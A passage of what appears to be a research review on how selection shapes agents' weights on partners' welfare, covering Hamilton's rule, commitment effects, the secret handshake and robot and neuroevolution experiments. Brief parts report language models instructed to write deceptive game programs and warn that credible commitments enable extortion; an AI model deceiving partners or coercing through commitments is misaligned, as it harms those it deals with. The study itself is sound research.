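The full rule allows any number of such terms, each a benefit multiplied by its own relatedness. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, gives the example of help that is useful up to a point and harmful beyond it, which requires a term for the square of the amount of help. Food given to a partner near its set point could have this effect.

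Biologists disagree about whether the simple rule needs replacing. One way to keep rb > c is to fit a straight line to data on who helped and how many offspring each individual had, and take b and c from its slopes. Van Veelen (2018) explains in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* that the rule cannot fail under this definition, though it can if b and c are defined by comparing what happens with and without the act. However, the fitted values can change as helpers become more common, which van Veelen treats as a sign that the model has left something out. Another option, described in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, is to leave b and c unchanged and use a more complex measure of relatedness.

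Allen notes that van Veelen's method describes selection but does not predict its outcome, which has to be specified in advance. This limitation matters less in a simulation, because the designer knows how each act affects fitness and can put those effects directly into the rule.

Even so, w = r can hold when agents can adjust their help in small steps. In the joint effort Alger described, each partner's contribution changed the return on the other's, and altruists of weight r still behaved like the stable type. The equality is more likely to fail for all-or-nothing acts, such as handing over a whole meal.

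### Stake and welfare trade-off ratios

An agent's stake in its partner, s, is the fitness that returns to the agent for each unit of fitness the partner gains. Helping raises the agent's own fitness whenever sb > c, where b is the partner's gain and c is the fitness the agent gives up to help. This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule but does not require the agents to be related. Maasai herders, for example, give livestock to partners in need under a system called osotua, which makes both herds more likely to survive.

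In the earlier derivation with b = 1, a helper with stake s gets back s each time it helps, so its advantage over a selfish variant becomes (r + s)w − w²/2, and selection favours a weight of r + s. If r is 0.25 and s is 0.3, acts with a fitness cost below 0.3 benefit the helper itself. Acts that cost between 0.3 and 0.55 are altruistic and spread because of relatedness. Selection works against acts that cost more than 0.55.

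When agents meet at random, selection favours a weight of s. Coupling could spread this way among Yoshida and Man's agents if those that ran longer left more copies. A stake is a less secure basis for coupling than relatedness if the partner is easy to replace, but it doesn't depend on whether the partner carries the same trait.

The welfare trade-off ratio, which Qi and colleagues infer from people's choices, is a weight closer to w, and it can be above zero towards a stranger. In one experiment that Alger and Weibull cite, about half of the participants chose 375 for themselves and 750 for another person over 400 each. They gave up 25 so that the other person would get 350 more, which requires a ratio above 25/350, or about 0.07. Some of them may have been returning a kindness, but in later experiments that removed this motive, some people were still willing to give up money to increase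 the total.

Chance encounters in a laboratory give r = 0, so these choices don't match the participants' relatedness. They may reflect habits from encounters outside the laboratory, where assortment and stakes are more common. Alger and Weibull expect people paired at random over a long experiment to become more selfish. They also expect the same person to show a high degree of morality towards family and a low one in an anonymous market. A measured ratio therefore shows how someone treats a particular partner now, but not whether selection would maintain that treatment.

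### Relatedness as an engineering rule

Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, built Hamilton's rule directly into robots so that they would accept a loss or a risk when this would help the team. They replaced fitness with productivity, such as how fast a robot is approaching its destination, and relatedness with the importance of the other robot's task divided by the importance of the robot's own.

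In their example, two robots have to swap places but push each other away when they get close. If each heads straight for its destination, they can block each other permanently. If they follow the rule and their tasks are equally important, they move around each other. If one robot's task is less important, that robot backs up and takes the longer detour. Butler and Egerstedt acknowledge that this first version measures cost and benefit in different units. Coupled agents would have the same problem if their drives used different scales.

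*Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism* (Butler, Certório and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to robots that explore dangerous areas. Each robot has a value. It multiplies each teammate's payoff by the teammate's value divided by its own, then adds the results to its own payoff. If one robot has a value of 1 and another a value of 4, the first weights the second's payoff at 4 and the second weights the first's at 0.25. The first robot would therefore give up 3 units of its own payoff to increase the second's by 1 unit.

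Butler and colleagues prove that a robot improves its weighted payoff exactly when it improves the team's total payoff, in which each robot's payoff is weighted by its value. In the example, the team loses 3 × 1 and gains 1 × 4, a net gain of 1. The robots can therefore pursue a common goal without a central planner, but they may settle on a plan that no single robot can improve even though a better one exists for the team. In simulations, the robots overlapped less in their exploration and shifted risk towards less valuable teammates, while covering about as much ground.

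These ratios are coupling weights, although both papers call them relatedness. The designer chooses them, they determine what a robot does, and they don't depend on which other robots carry the rule. They can also exceed 1, unlike r. Waibel and colleagues, by contrast, set relatedness by choosing which robots shared a group.

The difference has no practical effect while engineers control the code and every robot keeps it. It would matter if the engineers began copying the controllers of the best-performing robots. If they teamed robots at random and judged each by its own productivity, a controller that never gave way would score higher and spread, however important its teammates' tasks were. If they instead judged teams by their total productivity and copied every member of the best teams, a robot that gave way would share in the gain, and the rule of giving way could survive.

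## What changes when agents can see how strongly others are coupled?

If an agent's coupling weight is visible, its partner can adjust its behaviour in response. The weight then affects the agent's fitness both by making the agent accept losses to help its partner and by changing what the partner does. The agent can gain more from the partner's response than it loses by helping, so selection may favour a weight above zero even among agents that meet at random. Selection can also favour a weight below zero, which makes an agent willing to accept losses to harm its partner.

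### The commitment effect

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, illustrate the mechanism with the trust game. One player has 3 euros and can keep them or send them to a second player, who receives double the amount and decides how much to return. A selfish second player would return nothing, so the first player keeps the money. But if the first player can see that the second would rather return 4 euros than keep all 6, sending the money leaves the first player with 4 euros instead of 3, and the second with 2 instead of nothing. The second player gives up 4 euros, but receives the 6 only because the first player can see this willingness to return some of it.

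This is the commitment effect. It needs neither relatedness nor repeated meetings, only that others can tell who is committed.

The players in the trust game take turns, but commitment can also work when both act at once. Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, showed this with the joint effort from the previous section, in which an agent has

fitness = (m + ky)x − x²

Here k is again the effect of the partner's effort, y, on the return to the agent's own effort, x. Each agent knows both weights and chooses the effort that best serves its own goal, which is its own fitness plus w times its partner's. Its best response to an effort of y is

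x = [m + (1 + w)ky] / 2

When m = 10 and k = 0.5, two selfish agents each put in 6.67 and have a fitness of 44.4. Suppose one of them instead has a coupling weight of one third. If its partner can't see the weight and stays at 6.67, the coupled agent puts in 7.22 and its fitness falls to 44.1. A partner that can see the weight expects the extra effort, which makes the partner's own effort more productive, so it raises its effort to 6.82 out of self-interest. The coupled agent then puts in 7.27 and has a fitness of 44.6, which is more than a selfish agent gets with the same partner.

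The selfish partner does even better, at 46.5, but coupling still spreads because, while coupled agents are rare, nearly all selfish agents meet other selfish agents and get 44.4. Once every agent has a weight of one third, each puts in 7.5 and gets 46.9. Selection stops there, because a selfish variant in this population gets 46.5 and a variant with a weight of 0.5 gets 46.8.

The general formula for the stable weight is

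stable w = k / (2 − k)

The formula for w follows from how strongly a partner responds. By the best-response formula, when one agent adds a unit of effort, its partner adds (1 + w)k/2 units. When both put in the same effort, a unit from either one is worth the same amount to the other. An agent therefore does best if the weight it puts on its partner's gain, w, equals the effort its partner adds in return for each unit. Solving w = (1 + w)k/2 gives w = k/(2 − k), which is one third at k = 0.5. Part of the benefit an agent provides comes back to it through its partner's response, much as if it had a stake in the partner's gain.

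### Complements and substitutes

The sign of k determines the sign of the stable weight. If k is positive, the efforts are strategic complements, meaning that more effort by one party makes the other's effort more worthwhile, as when two hunters pursue an animal that neither could catch alone. If k is negative, the efforts are strategic substitutes, and more effort by one party makes the other's less worthwhile. For example, two people fishing in the same lake each leave fewer fish for the other.

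Bester and Güth considered only weights between 0 and 1. In 2000 the economists Friedel Bolle and Alex Possajennikov extended the model to negative weights. The same formula then gives a spiteful weight for substitutes. With m = 10 and k = −0.5, two selfish agents each fish with an effort of 4 and have a fitness of 16. The stable weight is −0.2, so an agent counts a loss to its partner as a gain one fifth as large.

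An agent with a weight of −0.2 fishes harder than a selfish one. A selfish partner that anticipates this cuts its effort from 4 to 3.95, because there will be fewer fish to catch. The spiteful agent puts in 4.21 and gets 16.07, slightly more than the 16 it would get by being selfish. Spite therefore spreads until every agent has this weight. Each then puts in 4.17 and gets 15.6, less than the selfish agents they replaced. A selfish variant still can't invade, because its spiteful partners would fish hard and it would respond by fishing less.

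Alger adds that selfish populations have this weakness under formulas other than Bester and Güth's. Heifetz and colleagues showed that, in a wide class of games where effort varies smoothly, some other visible preference can invade a population whose members each maximise their own fitness.

Spite can also mean contributing too little. In the *Appendix to The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (2021), Akdeniz and van Veelen describe a shared good to which each further contribution adds less than the one before. Two selfish players each contribute 1 and get a payoff of 9.90. If one player instead has a weight of −0.2, it contributes 0.83, its selfish partner makes up part of the shortfall by contributing 1.04, and the spiteful player's payoff rises to 9.95. If both are spiteful, each gets only 9.45.

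With a curved drive, feeding a hungry companion may resemble this shared good. If two agents can both feed a third, food from one makes food from the other less valuable, so each gains if the other expects it to do little. A visible coupling weight would encourage coupling more reliably in tasks that need two agents at once, such as moving an obstacle that neither can move alone.

### Adding relatedness

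Alger and Weibull (2012), in *A generalization of Hamilton's rules*, combined the commitment effect with relatedness. They found that the stable weight is above r for strategic complements and below r for strategic substitutes. The weight equals r only when neither party's effort changes how worthwhile the other's is. The table applies their result to the game above.

| Relatedness | Stable w, complements (k = 0.5) | Stable w, neither | Stable w, substitutes (k = −0.5) |
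|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.5 | 0.23 |

The middle column requires a slightly different game, in which each unit of effort benefits the partner by a fixed amount. If k is zero in Bester and Güth's formula, the partners don't affect each other, so the weight makes no difference.

Half-siblings fishing in the same lake, with r = 0.25, should be entirely selfish, because the advantage of looking tough exactly cancels the advantage of helping kin. If they hunted together instead, each should value the other's fitness more than half as much as its own. Alger suggests that visible preferences are a reasonable assumption for relatives, who often watch each other for years. Alger also suggests that generosity within families may therefore differ between regions. For example, whale hunting in the Arctic rewards teamwork, while one person's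 work on a family farm may substitute for another's.

Whether these results contradict Hamilton's rule depends on what counts as the act. In their slides *Evolutionary Stability, Cooperation, and Hamilton's Rule*, Alger and Weibull point out that the rule still holds if the act is having a certain weight rather than making a single contribution. The cost and benefit then cover all the weight's effects, including the partner's response. At k = 0.5, for example, the cost to an agent of a slightly higher weight is less than the cost of its extra effort alone, because its partner works harder too.

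The commitment effect disappears if the partner has no choices to make. In Yoshida and Man's two simpler tasks, and in both of Sanyal's, the partner can only wait for food, so making the possessor's weight visible would change nothing. Selection would still favour w = r, plus any stake. One agent's visible weight could change how the other behaves only in Yoshida and Man's two-dimensional field, where both agents can act.

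### Agents that ignore their partner's weight

A visible weight benefits an agent because its partner adjusts to it. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton (2022), in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, added agents that do not adjust. These agents commit to a fixed action, such as a fishing effort of 4, whatever weight their partner has. A spiteful agent with a weight of −0.2 gets 16.07 with a selfish partner that fishes less in response, but only 15.96 with a partner that always puts in 4. Spite gains the agent nothing against the fixed partner, because it can't make that partner fish less.

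Once the model includes fixed-action agents, no strategy is evolutionarily stable. In the teamwork case, agents in a population with a weight of one third each put in 7.5. A variant that always puts in 7.5 does as well as they do, both against them and against copies of itself, so selection doesn't remove it and it can become more common by drift. But a selfish agent gets 47.3 when paired with this variant, while a coupled agent gets 46.9, so coupling becomes less advantageous as the variant spreads.

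Selection works further against coupling if the computation needed to adjust to a partner reduces fitness. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that if adjusting agents lose any fitness this way, however little, and fixed-action agents lose none, the only stable strategy is the fixed action that two selfish agents would choose. In the teamwork case, that action is an effort of 6.67.

That result applies to agents that play a single game. An agent that plays many different games needs a separate fixed action for each, while a coupled agent can use the same weight in all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore simulated agents that played two versions of Bester and Güth's game with different values of k. They penalized fixed-action agents for each distinct action they used, and penalized coupled agents once for their weight and slightly more for working out responses. In each of 30 rounds,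 the ten agents usually switched to whatever strategy would have done best against a randomly chosen member of the population.

When the cost per action was high enough, the population settled on a non-zero coupling weight. When one game had k close to zero and the other's k ranged from −0.9 to 0.9, the weight was spiteful if the second k was strongly negative and altruistic if it was strongly positive. When the agents spent equal time on games with k = 0.5 and k = −0.5, the weight was above zero, probably because much more fitness was at stake in the teamwork game. When 90 per cent of games were competitive, the population converged on a spiteful weight and its total payoff was close to the lowest observed.

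This shows that complexity costs can restore the commitment effect, but not that they usually do. DiGiovanni and colleagues chose roughly the smallest cost per action that reliably produced coupled populations. It was 100 to 200 times the cost of working out responses, a ratio they admit might look unrealistically large. They argue that an agent develops its general method of deciding only once, whereas it must learn a new rule for every situation and recognise when to use it. The cost per action was also small compared with earnings, at less than 2 per cent of what selfish agents earn in either game when k is 0.5 or −0.5.

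They suggest that agents trained together by reinforcement learning might acquire such weights, because developers often penalise complicated behaviour in training and neural networks tend to learn simple functions. This is somewhat plausible for homeostatic agents, because their coupling weight is a single number that can apply to every task. It is less plausible if the agents train on only one task, where a fixed habit would work just as well.

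### The secret handshake

A weight of one third is stable against other weights, but agents that have it could do better. If both partners in the teamwork case had a weight of 1, each would put in 10 and get 50. A population of such agents isn't stable in Bester and Güth's model, because a variant with a weight of one third would put in only 8 and get 52. But a more flexible variant could get 50 without being exploited.

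The economist Arthur Robson described such a variant in 1990, in an argument known as the secret handshake. Its carriers recognise each other by some signal and cooperate fully with each other, but behave like everyone else with the rest of the population. In a population that puts in 7.5, they would put in 7.5 and get 46.9 with ordinary members, but put in 10 and get 50 with each other. They never do worse than the others and sometimes do better, so they spread.

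The handshake resembles the greenbeard effect in fire ants. It works against any population that misses out on gains from cooperation, including selfish and spiteful ones. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, note that this is why only efficient outcomes, those with the highest total fitness, can be stable in models where preferences are visible and can be of any kind. Bester and Güth's stable weight survives because agents in their model can put a weight on a partner's fitness but can't treat one kind of partner differently from another.

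The handshake can fail if the existing population already uses every available signal, because newcomers then have none left by which to recognise each other. It can also fail because the population may respond to the new signal in a way that harms its carriers. DiGiovanni and colleagues add that telling partners apart takes more computation than always doing the same thing. When handshakers are rare and meet at random, they almost never meet each other, so the extra computation brings them almost no benefit. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved this for a single game and conjecture that it holds across many. Even slight relatedness would weaken the argument, because rare handshakers would then meet often enough to make up for a small amount of extra computation.

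Another danger is an impostor that gives the signal, benefits from the handshake, and puts in little effort. Heller and Mohlin modelled this by letting individuals evolve both their preferences and their skill at deception. Greater skill directly reduces fitness, but gives an individual some chance of seeing its partner's preferences while misleading the partner about its own intentions. An efficient outcome is stable only if the gain from cheating is smaller than the effective cost of deception, which is the fitness lost to the skill divided by the chance that it fools the least skilled individuals.

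Heller and Mohlin's theorem covers games with a limited number of actions, but the teamwork case gives an idea of the sizes involved. If both partners are supposed to put in 10, one that secretly puts in 7.5 gets 56.25 instead of 50, a gain of 6.25. If the skill lowers fitness by 1 unit and works one time in ten, the average loss per success is 10 units, which exceeds the gain, so cooperation holds. Cheats can invade if the skill works one time in four, because the loss per success is then only 4 units.

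### Would a coupling weight be visible?

Selection can favour coupling even if partners see the weight only some of the time. Suppose a rare coupled agent enters the selfish population of the teamwork case, and any partner that can't see its weight assumes it is selfish. Selection then favours a weight of one third if partners see it in at least 63 per cent of encounters. For a weight of 0.1, 19 per cent is enough, because the agent loses much less when its partner doesn't see the weight. If partners never see the weight, the commitment effect vanishes and selection again favours a weight of r. According to *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018), newcomers using the secret handshake can also destabilise an outcome that is worse for everyone than some alternative, as long as preferences are visible often enough.

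In the coupling experiments, agents could see a partner's energy but not its coupling weight. When Yoshida and Man's agents had only a partner's outward signals, they inferred its state from how they would display the same state themselves. A selfish agent and a strongly coupled one with the same energy would look alike.

A partner could learn more from watching what an agent does. Each gift or refusal puts a bound on the coupling weight, as with people's choices between sums of money. If the observer knows both agents' deficits and the shape of the drive, a few such choices would be enough to estimate the weight quite closely. But an agent with no coupling might make the same choices because it has a stake in its partner's survival, or because it is generous only while others are watching.

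The commitment effect may arise even if partners only respond to each other's behaviour. Alger points out that Bester and Güth's agents behave like those in biological models of negotiation, in which each party repeatedly adjusts its effort to the other's last one. In the teamwork case, a coupled agent with a weight of one third would start by putting in 7.22 against a selfish partner's 6.67. The partner would respond with 6.81, the coupled agent with 7.27, and they would soon reach the same efforts as if the weight had been visible from the start. The effect then holds if the efforts they settle on matter more than the early rounds. However, a selfish agent that planned ahead could also keep its effort high to draw more out of its partner, and selection would then not favour the coupled one.

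Unlike animals, artificial agents can be studied by inspecting their programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models can predict behaviour from code. They used 239 programs written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The models had to judge whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when meaningless strings replaced all the names in the code. Programs that made random choices were harder to judge.

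Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models write programs to play against each other, with each model able to read its opponent's previous program. They told some models to use their code to mislead opponents when this would help. These deceptive models did not do substantially better than their opponents, which suggests that readable code makes impostors less of a threat, at least in games this simple.

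Whether others could read an agent's coupling weight depends on how the agent works. Sanyal's agent chooses actions with a planner that contains the weight, so anyone with access to the program could look it up. In Yoshida and Man's agents, the weight is part of the reward used in training. The trained neural network has thousands or millions of connection strengths, none of them labelled w, so an inspector would have to trust the training records or test the network's behaviour. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) counts access to a model's network weights, like access to code, as a form of transparency, but a partner that can read those weights may still not understand them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mention an earlier experiment in which reinforcement learning agents that were transparent to each other failed to settle on cooperation.

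A designer could instead publish the weight and give the agent a verifiable identity. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) makes a similar proposal for AI agents that act on behalf of people. If others can identify the system an agent runs on, restrictions built into that system can make the agent's cooperation credible, even when they can't observe what its user wants. The weight would also have to be hard to change after it is published. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself so that backing out is impossible or costly, and a published weight that the owner can quietly set to zero doesn't meet that definition.

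The same report warns that agents who can make credible commitments can also use them for extortion and brinkmanship. In Bester and Güth's game, a verifiable weight of −0.2 is as useful to an agent at the lake as a verifiable weight of one third is to an agent in a team. A designer who made weights visible to protect helping would therefore need to know which kind of task the agents face. If their efforts are substitutes, selection would favour a weight of r when weights are hidden and a lower weight when they are visible.

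## What happened when helping agents were put under selection?

The predictions so far come from equations, but several research groups have also let simulated helpers compete, often over hundreds of generations. Their results mostly agree with the theory. In most of these experiments, the agents inherited a behaviour, usually as the connection strengths of a small neural network. In a few, they inherited a weight on others' rewards, but no experiment had them inherit a homeostatic coupling weight.

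### Robots that share food

Waibel and colleagues could set relatedness, cost and benefit separately, which biologists can rarely do with animals. In their simulation, eight small robots search a half-metre arena for food items and push them to a white wall. Each robot has 33 genes, one per connection in its neural network. One of the network's outputs determines whether the robot shares an item it has delivered. If it keeps the item, it gains c points of fitness. If it shares, it gains nothing and the other seven robots split b points.

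Each population had 200 such groups. Waibel and colleagues got values of r between 0 and 1 by mixing clones with unrelated robots. For example, in a group of seven clones and one unrelated robot, 42 of the 56 ways to pick a robot and a groupmate give two clones, so r is about 0.75. They ran 20 populations for 500 generations at each of the 25 combinations of five values of r and five ratios of c to b.

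At the start, robots shared about half of their items. Sharing rose where r exceeded c/b and nearly vanished where r was lower. Where the two were equal, the average stayed near one half but the populations diverged, with more than ten times as much variance as in the other conditions. Hamilton's rule predicts this drift, because sharing then doesn't change how many copies a genome leaves.

Many derivations of Hamilton's rule assume that genes have small, independent effects. The rule predicted the outcome of Waibel and colleagues' experiment even though the robots' genes violated that assumption. When the team tested single mutations of medium size, more than 40 per cent changed a robot's foraging performance by over a quarter. In nearly 60 per cent of cases, a mutation's effect depended on another gene. However, a shared item was worth the same whatever the recipients did, so the experiment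 did not test cases in which benefits are not additive.

The experiment also can't show which coupling weight selection would favour, because each population had a single ratio of cost to benefit, and all weights above that ratio would have the same effect. The robots were also equally hungry, so none had a greater need for the others to respond to.

*Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (Winfield, 2024) describes related work by the same group in which robots could push small items alone or large ones together. Unrelated robots evolved to take the small items, while related robots pushed the large ones to their own disadvantage. Winfield notes that the model represents social animals in general rather than a particular species, but does not think this limits its value.

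### Robots that free a stuck partner

Sharing was quick and easy for Waibel's robots, whereas André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, studied help that takes time and skill. Two simulated robots forage in an arena of one square metre. Now and then a robot gets stuck and turns blue. It frees itself after about 2,000 time steps on average, or five times faster if its partner comes within a centimetre and stays there. The partner can't forage while it waits.

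André and Nolfi evolved ten populations of 100 robots with random partners and ten in which every robot worked with its own clone. They measured how often robots would help by accident by making the stuck partner invisible. After 500 generations, the clones helped about four times as often as that, while unrelated robots helped less often than that. The unrelated robots kept away from stuck partners, since a robot that collides with one can have trouble getting loose.

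André and Nolfi also used artificial selection to breed a Helper that always helps, a Selfish robot that almost never does, and a Reciprocator that helps partners that have helped it. The table shows the payoff each robot in the left-hand column receives with each kind of partner.

| Robot | With Selfish | With Helper | With Reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 152 | 205 | 160 |
| Helper | 132 | 198 | 175 |
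| Reciprocator | 147 | 203 | 173 |

With these payoffs, helping would need more relatedness to start than to persist. A rare Helper among Selfish robots meets another Helper with probability r and gets 132 + 66r on average, which exceeds the Selfish robots' 152 when r is above 0.30. Once Helpers are common, a rare Selfish robot gets 205 − 53r, which is less than the Helpers' 198 when r is above 0.13. The theory predicts this difference when helpers gain extra from each other's help.

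Helping can't be maintained when relatedness is zero (r = 0). André and Nolfi started ten populations with the Helper genotype and paired the robots at random, much as a designer might build helpful agents and then let them compete. Selection quickly reduced helping.

André and Nolfi tested whether reciprocity could lead unrelated robots to help each other. They gave each robot a memory neuron that recorded how often its partner had freed it, and evolved ten populations for 2,000 generations with random partners. Helping stayed as rare as before, and the memory had no effect on it.

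André and Nolfi had bred a Reciprocator, so the robots' networks were capable of reciprocity. A Reciprocator scores 173 when paired with another Reciprocator, more than the 160 a Selfish robot scores with the same partner. With a Selfish partner, however, a Reciprocator scores 147 and a Selfish robot scores 152, so Reciprocators spread only once they make up about 27 per cent of the population. When André and Nolfi added about one Reciprocator per generation by hand, reciprocity persisted in every run.

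Reciprocity never got started by itself, because a good Reciprocator differed from the Selfish robot in at least 15 of its 182 connection strengths, and in 25 on average. Robots with only some of these changes did badly. Some were so attracted to their partner that they neglected to eat, and others ran into it and could not get away. Selection could not improve these robots step by step, because reciprocating only benefits a robot when enough others already do it. Helping between clones can improve gradually, because even slightly better help benefits a copy of the helper.

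A coupling weight might be easier to evolve than either kind of helping. If an agent can already find and deliver food, a mutation to one number is enough to make it more generous. Making that number depend on the partner's past behaviour would again take several changes at once.

### Parents that feed their young

*Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to putting homeostatic agents under selection. Its agents have a simple physiology and no fitness score. An agent is born with 65 units of energy, loses 0.1 at every time step and 1 more for each action, and dies if its energy falls below zero. Eating a plant restores 20 units. An agent with at least 85 units can use 30 to produce an offspring, which receives a slightly mutated copy of its neural network. Up to 2,500 agents live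 on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, and the simulation never resets.

An agent can also feed a neighbour it is facing, which transfers one plant's worth of energy. It can see which agents are infants (younger than 100 steps) and which are its own offspring. Feeding them does not help the feeder survive or reproduce again.

Parent and offspring have almost identical networks, so Taylor-Davies and colleagues put r close to 1. Feeding should then spread if a meal adds more to the infant's fitness than it takes from the parent's. The infant gains as much energy as the parent loses, so any difference must come from how that energy affects each one's survival. To increase that difference, the researchers made infancy harder in one of three ways: infants got less energy from a plant, often failed to eat, or often failed to move. They ran each setting 20 times for 500,000 steps.

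The benefit of a meal was estimated by comparing the lifespans of infants fed by other agents with those of unfed infants. The estimated benefit was larger in harsher settings. In runs with a larger benefit, agents did more feeding and directed more of it at their own offspring.

Counting the meals that went to offspring would have exaggerated this selectivity, because infants that can hardly move stay near their parents. Taylor-Davies and colleagues therefore subtracted the share of encounters in which an agent happened to be facing its own offspring. All the relationships were positive and statistically significant, and the table shows how much of the variation between runs each one explained.

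| What made infancy harder | Benefit and amount of feeding | Benefit and selectivity | Selectivity and amount of feeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less energy from food | 31% | 14% | 81% |
| Failed attempts to eat | 14% | 4% | 85% |
| Failed attempts to move | 30% | 25% | 86% |
| All runs combined | 25% | 12% | 71% |

The benefit explains only about a quarter of the variation in feeding, and the estimate is rough. An infant that lives longer has more time to be fed, so some of the apparent benefit may arise because longer survival leads to more feeding. The link between selectivity and the amount of feeding is much stronger. Populations that fed a lot nearly always fed their own young, as kin selection predicts, because a meal given to a stranger takes just as much from the giver and does little for copies of the giver's network.

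Taylor-Davies and colleagues then tested how help reached relatives. The benefit of a meal predicted feeding and selectivity less well when they removed the marker that identified an agent's offspring, and even less well when they instead placed newborns at random on the grid. Being born next to a parent therefore mattered more than being identified by the marker.

Energy determines who survives in this simulation, but the agents have no set point or drive, and they do not learn during their lives. Their networks receive no information about anyone's energy, including their own, so a parent can't tell a starving infant from a full one. Selection produced a tendency to feed infants, particularly the agent's own, but it could not act on the weight an agent gives to an infant's deficit, because the agents have no such weight.

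### When the reward itself evolves

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) let selection act on what agents find rewarding. Their agents played two games in groups of five. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. Cleaning brings no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby, so players who pick too fast ruin the orchard.

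Each agent learned by reinforcement to maximise its score (its apples minus any penalties) plus an extra reward. A tiny neural network calculated the extra reward from what all five players had recently earned, so agents with different networks could differ in how much others' earnings affected their reward. Selection, however, depended only on the score.

Under random matching, agents with their own reward network did no better in Cleanup than agents without one, and both had total scores of about zero. In Harvest they did only moderately better. Wang and colleagues report that the networks tended to evolve to be selfish, as theory predicts at r = 0.

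Assortative matching ranked agents by recent cooperation and grouped those of similar rank. In Cleanup, the ranking depended on how much an agent had cleaned in its last game. Groups scored very highly in both games, but only if the agents also had reward networks. Without them, assortative matching made no difference, probably because each agent still learned only from its own apples. Nothing reinforced cleaning, so there was little cooperation for selection to favor.

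Wang and colleagues got equally good results from random matching by evolving the reward networks separately from the rest of the agent. In each game, all five players used copies of one reward network. Selection acted on each player's behaviour according to that player's score, and on the reward network according to the group's total. Although the players were matched at random, they shared a reward network, so relatedness (r) for that network was effectively 1.

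The evolved networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find others' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the networks gave large weights of opposite sign to two combinations of players' earnings, which Wang and colleagues think kept agents from overpicking. A single coupling weight may therefore be too simple for some tasks. The networks also responded to what others had earned, whereas a coupling weight responds to what a partner lacks.

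### Evolving a weight that partners can see

In *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, Salahshour and Couzin (2025) let a single trait evolve, the weight each agent puts on its partner's payoff. In their main simulations, 10,000 agents met at random, saw each other's weights and chose the actions that best served their own weighted goals. Every agent started out selfish, and reproduction depended on actual payoffs.

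The game was a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 5, a lone cooperator gets 0 and two defectors get 1 each. Suppose two cooperators get 4.5 each. When the weights are converted to w, an agent prefers to return cooperation if its w is above 0.11, and cooperates even with a defector if its w is above 0.25. An agent between these values cooperates only with partners whose weights make them willing to cooperate too. Cooperation evolved when the reward for mutual cooperation was above 4, because this conditional range exists only above that reward.

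The weights kept cycling. Conditional cooperators sometimes fail to cooperate with each other, so unconditional cooperators earn more and replace them. Selfish agents then exploit the unconditional cooperators, and once selfish agents are common, conditional cooperators do best again. The commitment effect produces this cycle, so the result doesn't carry over to hidden weights.

*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) fixes the weight by formula. Each agent adds the others' rewards to its own, after multiplying each reward by the share of genes the two agents have in common. This share is not the same as r. If every agent shared three quarters of its genes with every other agent, they would all use a weight of 0.75, but r between random partners would be zero. A variant that ignored the formula could then spread.

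### Inherited morals and stolen energy

In two other recent experiments, agents must manage a store of energy or health, but neither experiment has a weight that can evolve. *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to play hunter-gatherers who lose health over time and can give some of it to others. Each run began with two agents of each of four moral types. Self-focused agents cared only for themselves, kin-focused agents for their family, reciprocal agents for those who showed similar concern, and universal agents for everyone. A prompt set each agent's type, and offspring inherited it unchanged.

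When food was plentiful and agents could see each other's types, the kin-focused type survived to step 80 in six of eight runs, the universal type in four, and the reciprocal and selfish types in two each. When agents could not see each other's types, the universal type survived in all four runs and the selfish type in none.

The selfish type's poor performance is little evidence of how a selfish variant, as defined here, would do, because Zhou and colleagues' selfish agents do not feed their young, and newborns usually need feeding to survive. The kin-focused agents, which fed their own children and benefited from the universal agents' early generosity, are closer to the variant that threatens a population of helpers. There was also no mutation, so a less generous version of a helpful type could never appear.

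*Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) reports that restraint evolved even when partners were random. The experiment started with 16,384 short programs made of random bytes. Paired programs spent energy on every instruction and reproduced by overwriting their partner's code with their own. They could also steal energy, though some was lost in the transfer, and stealing stayed rare. In a separate set of runs, thieves made up about a fifth of the population whether theft recovered 25 or 95 per cent of the energy taken, so the energy lost in transfer does not by itself explain why thieves failed to take over.

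In a simpler model by Jha and colleagues, the outcome depends on the order of events. If agents interact first and their energy afterwards determines who reproduces, thieves take over. If one agent copies itself onto the other before they interact, cooperators win. This fits Hamilton's rule because the partners, though paired at random, are copies of each other by the time they interact, so r is 1. Cooperators also win if reproduction depends on energy before the interaction, because theft then can't affect who reproduces.

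"Cooperation" in these experiments means leaving a partner's energy alone. The programs still destroy each other's code, and none of them gives energy away.

### How close has anyone come to evolving a coupling weight?

In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) simulated prey that gain energy from food, die if their energy runs out and reproduce if they have enough. Each newborn learns its behaviour from scratch by reinforcement. It inherits only the weights in its reward function, which evolve over generations and include a social weight for seeing other prey nearby.

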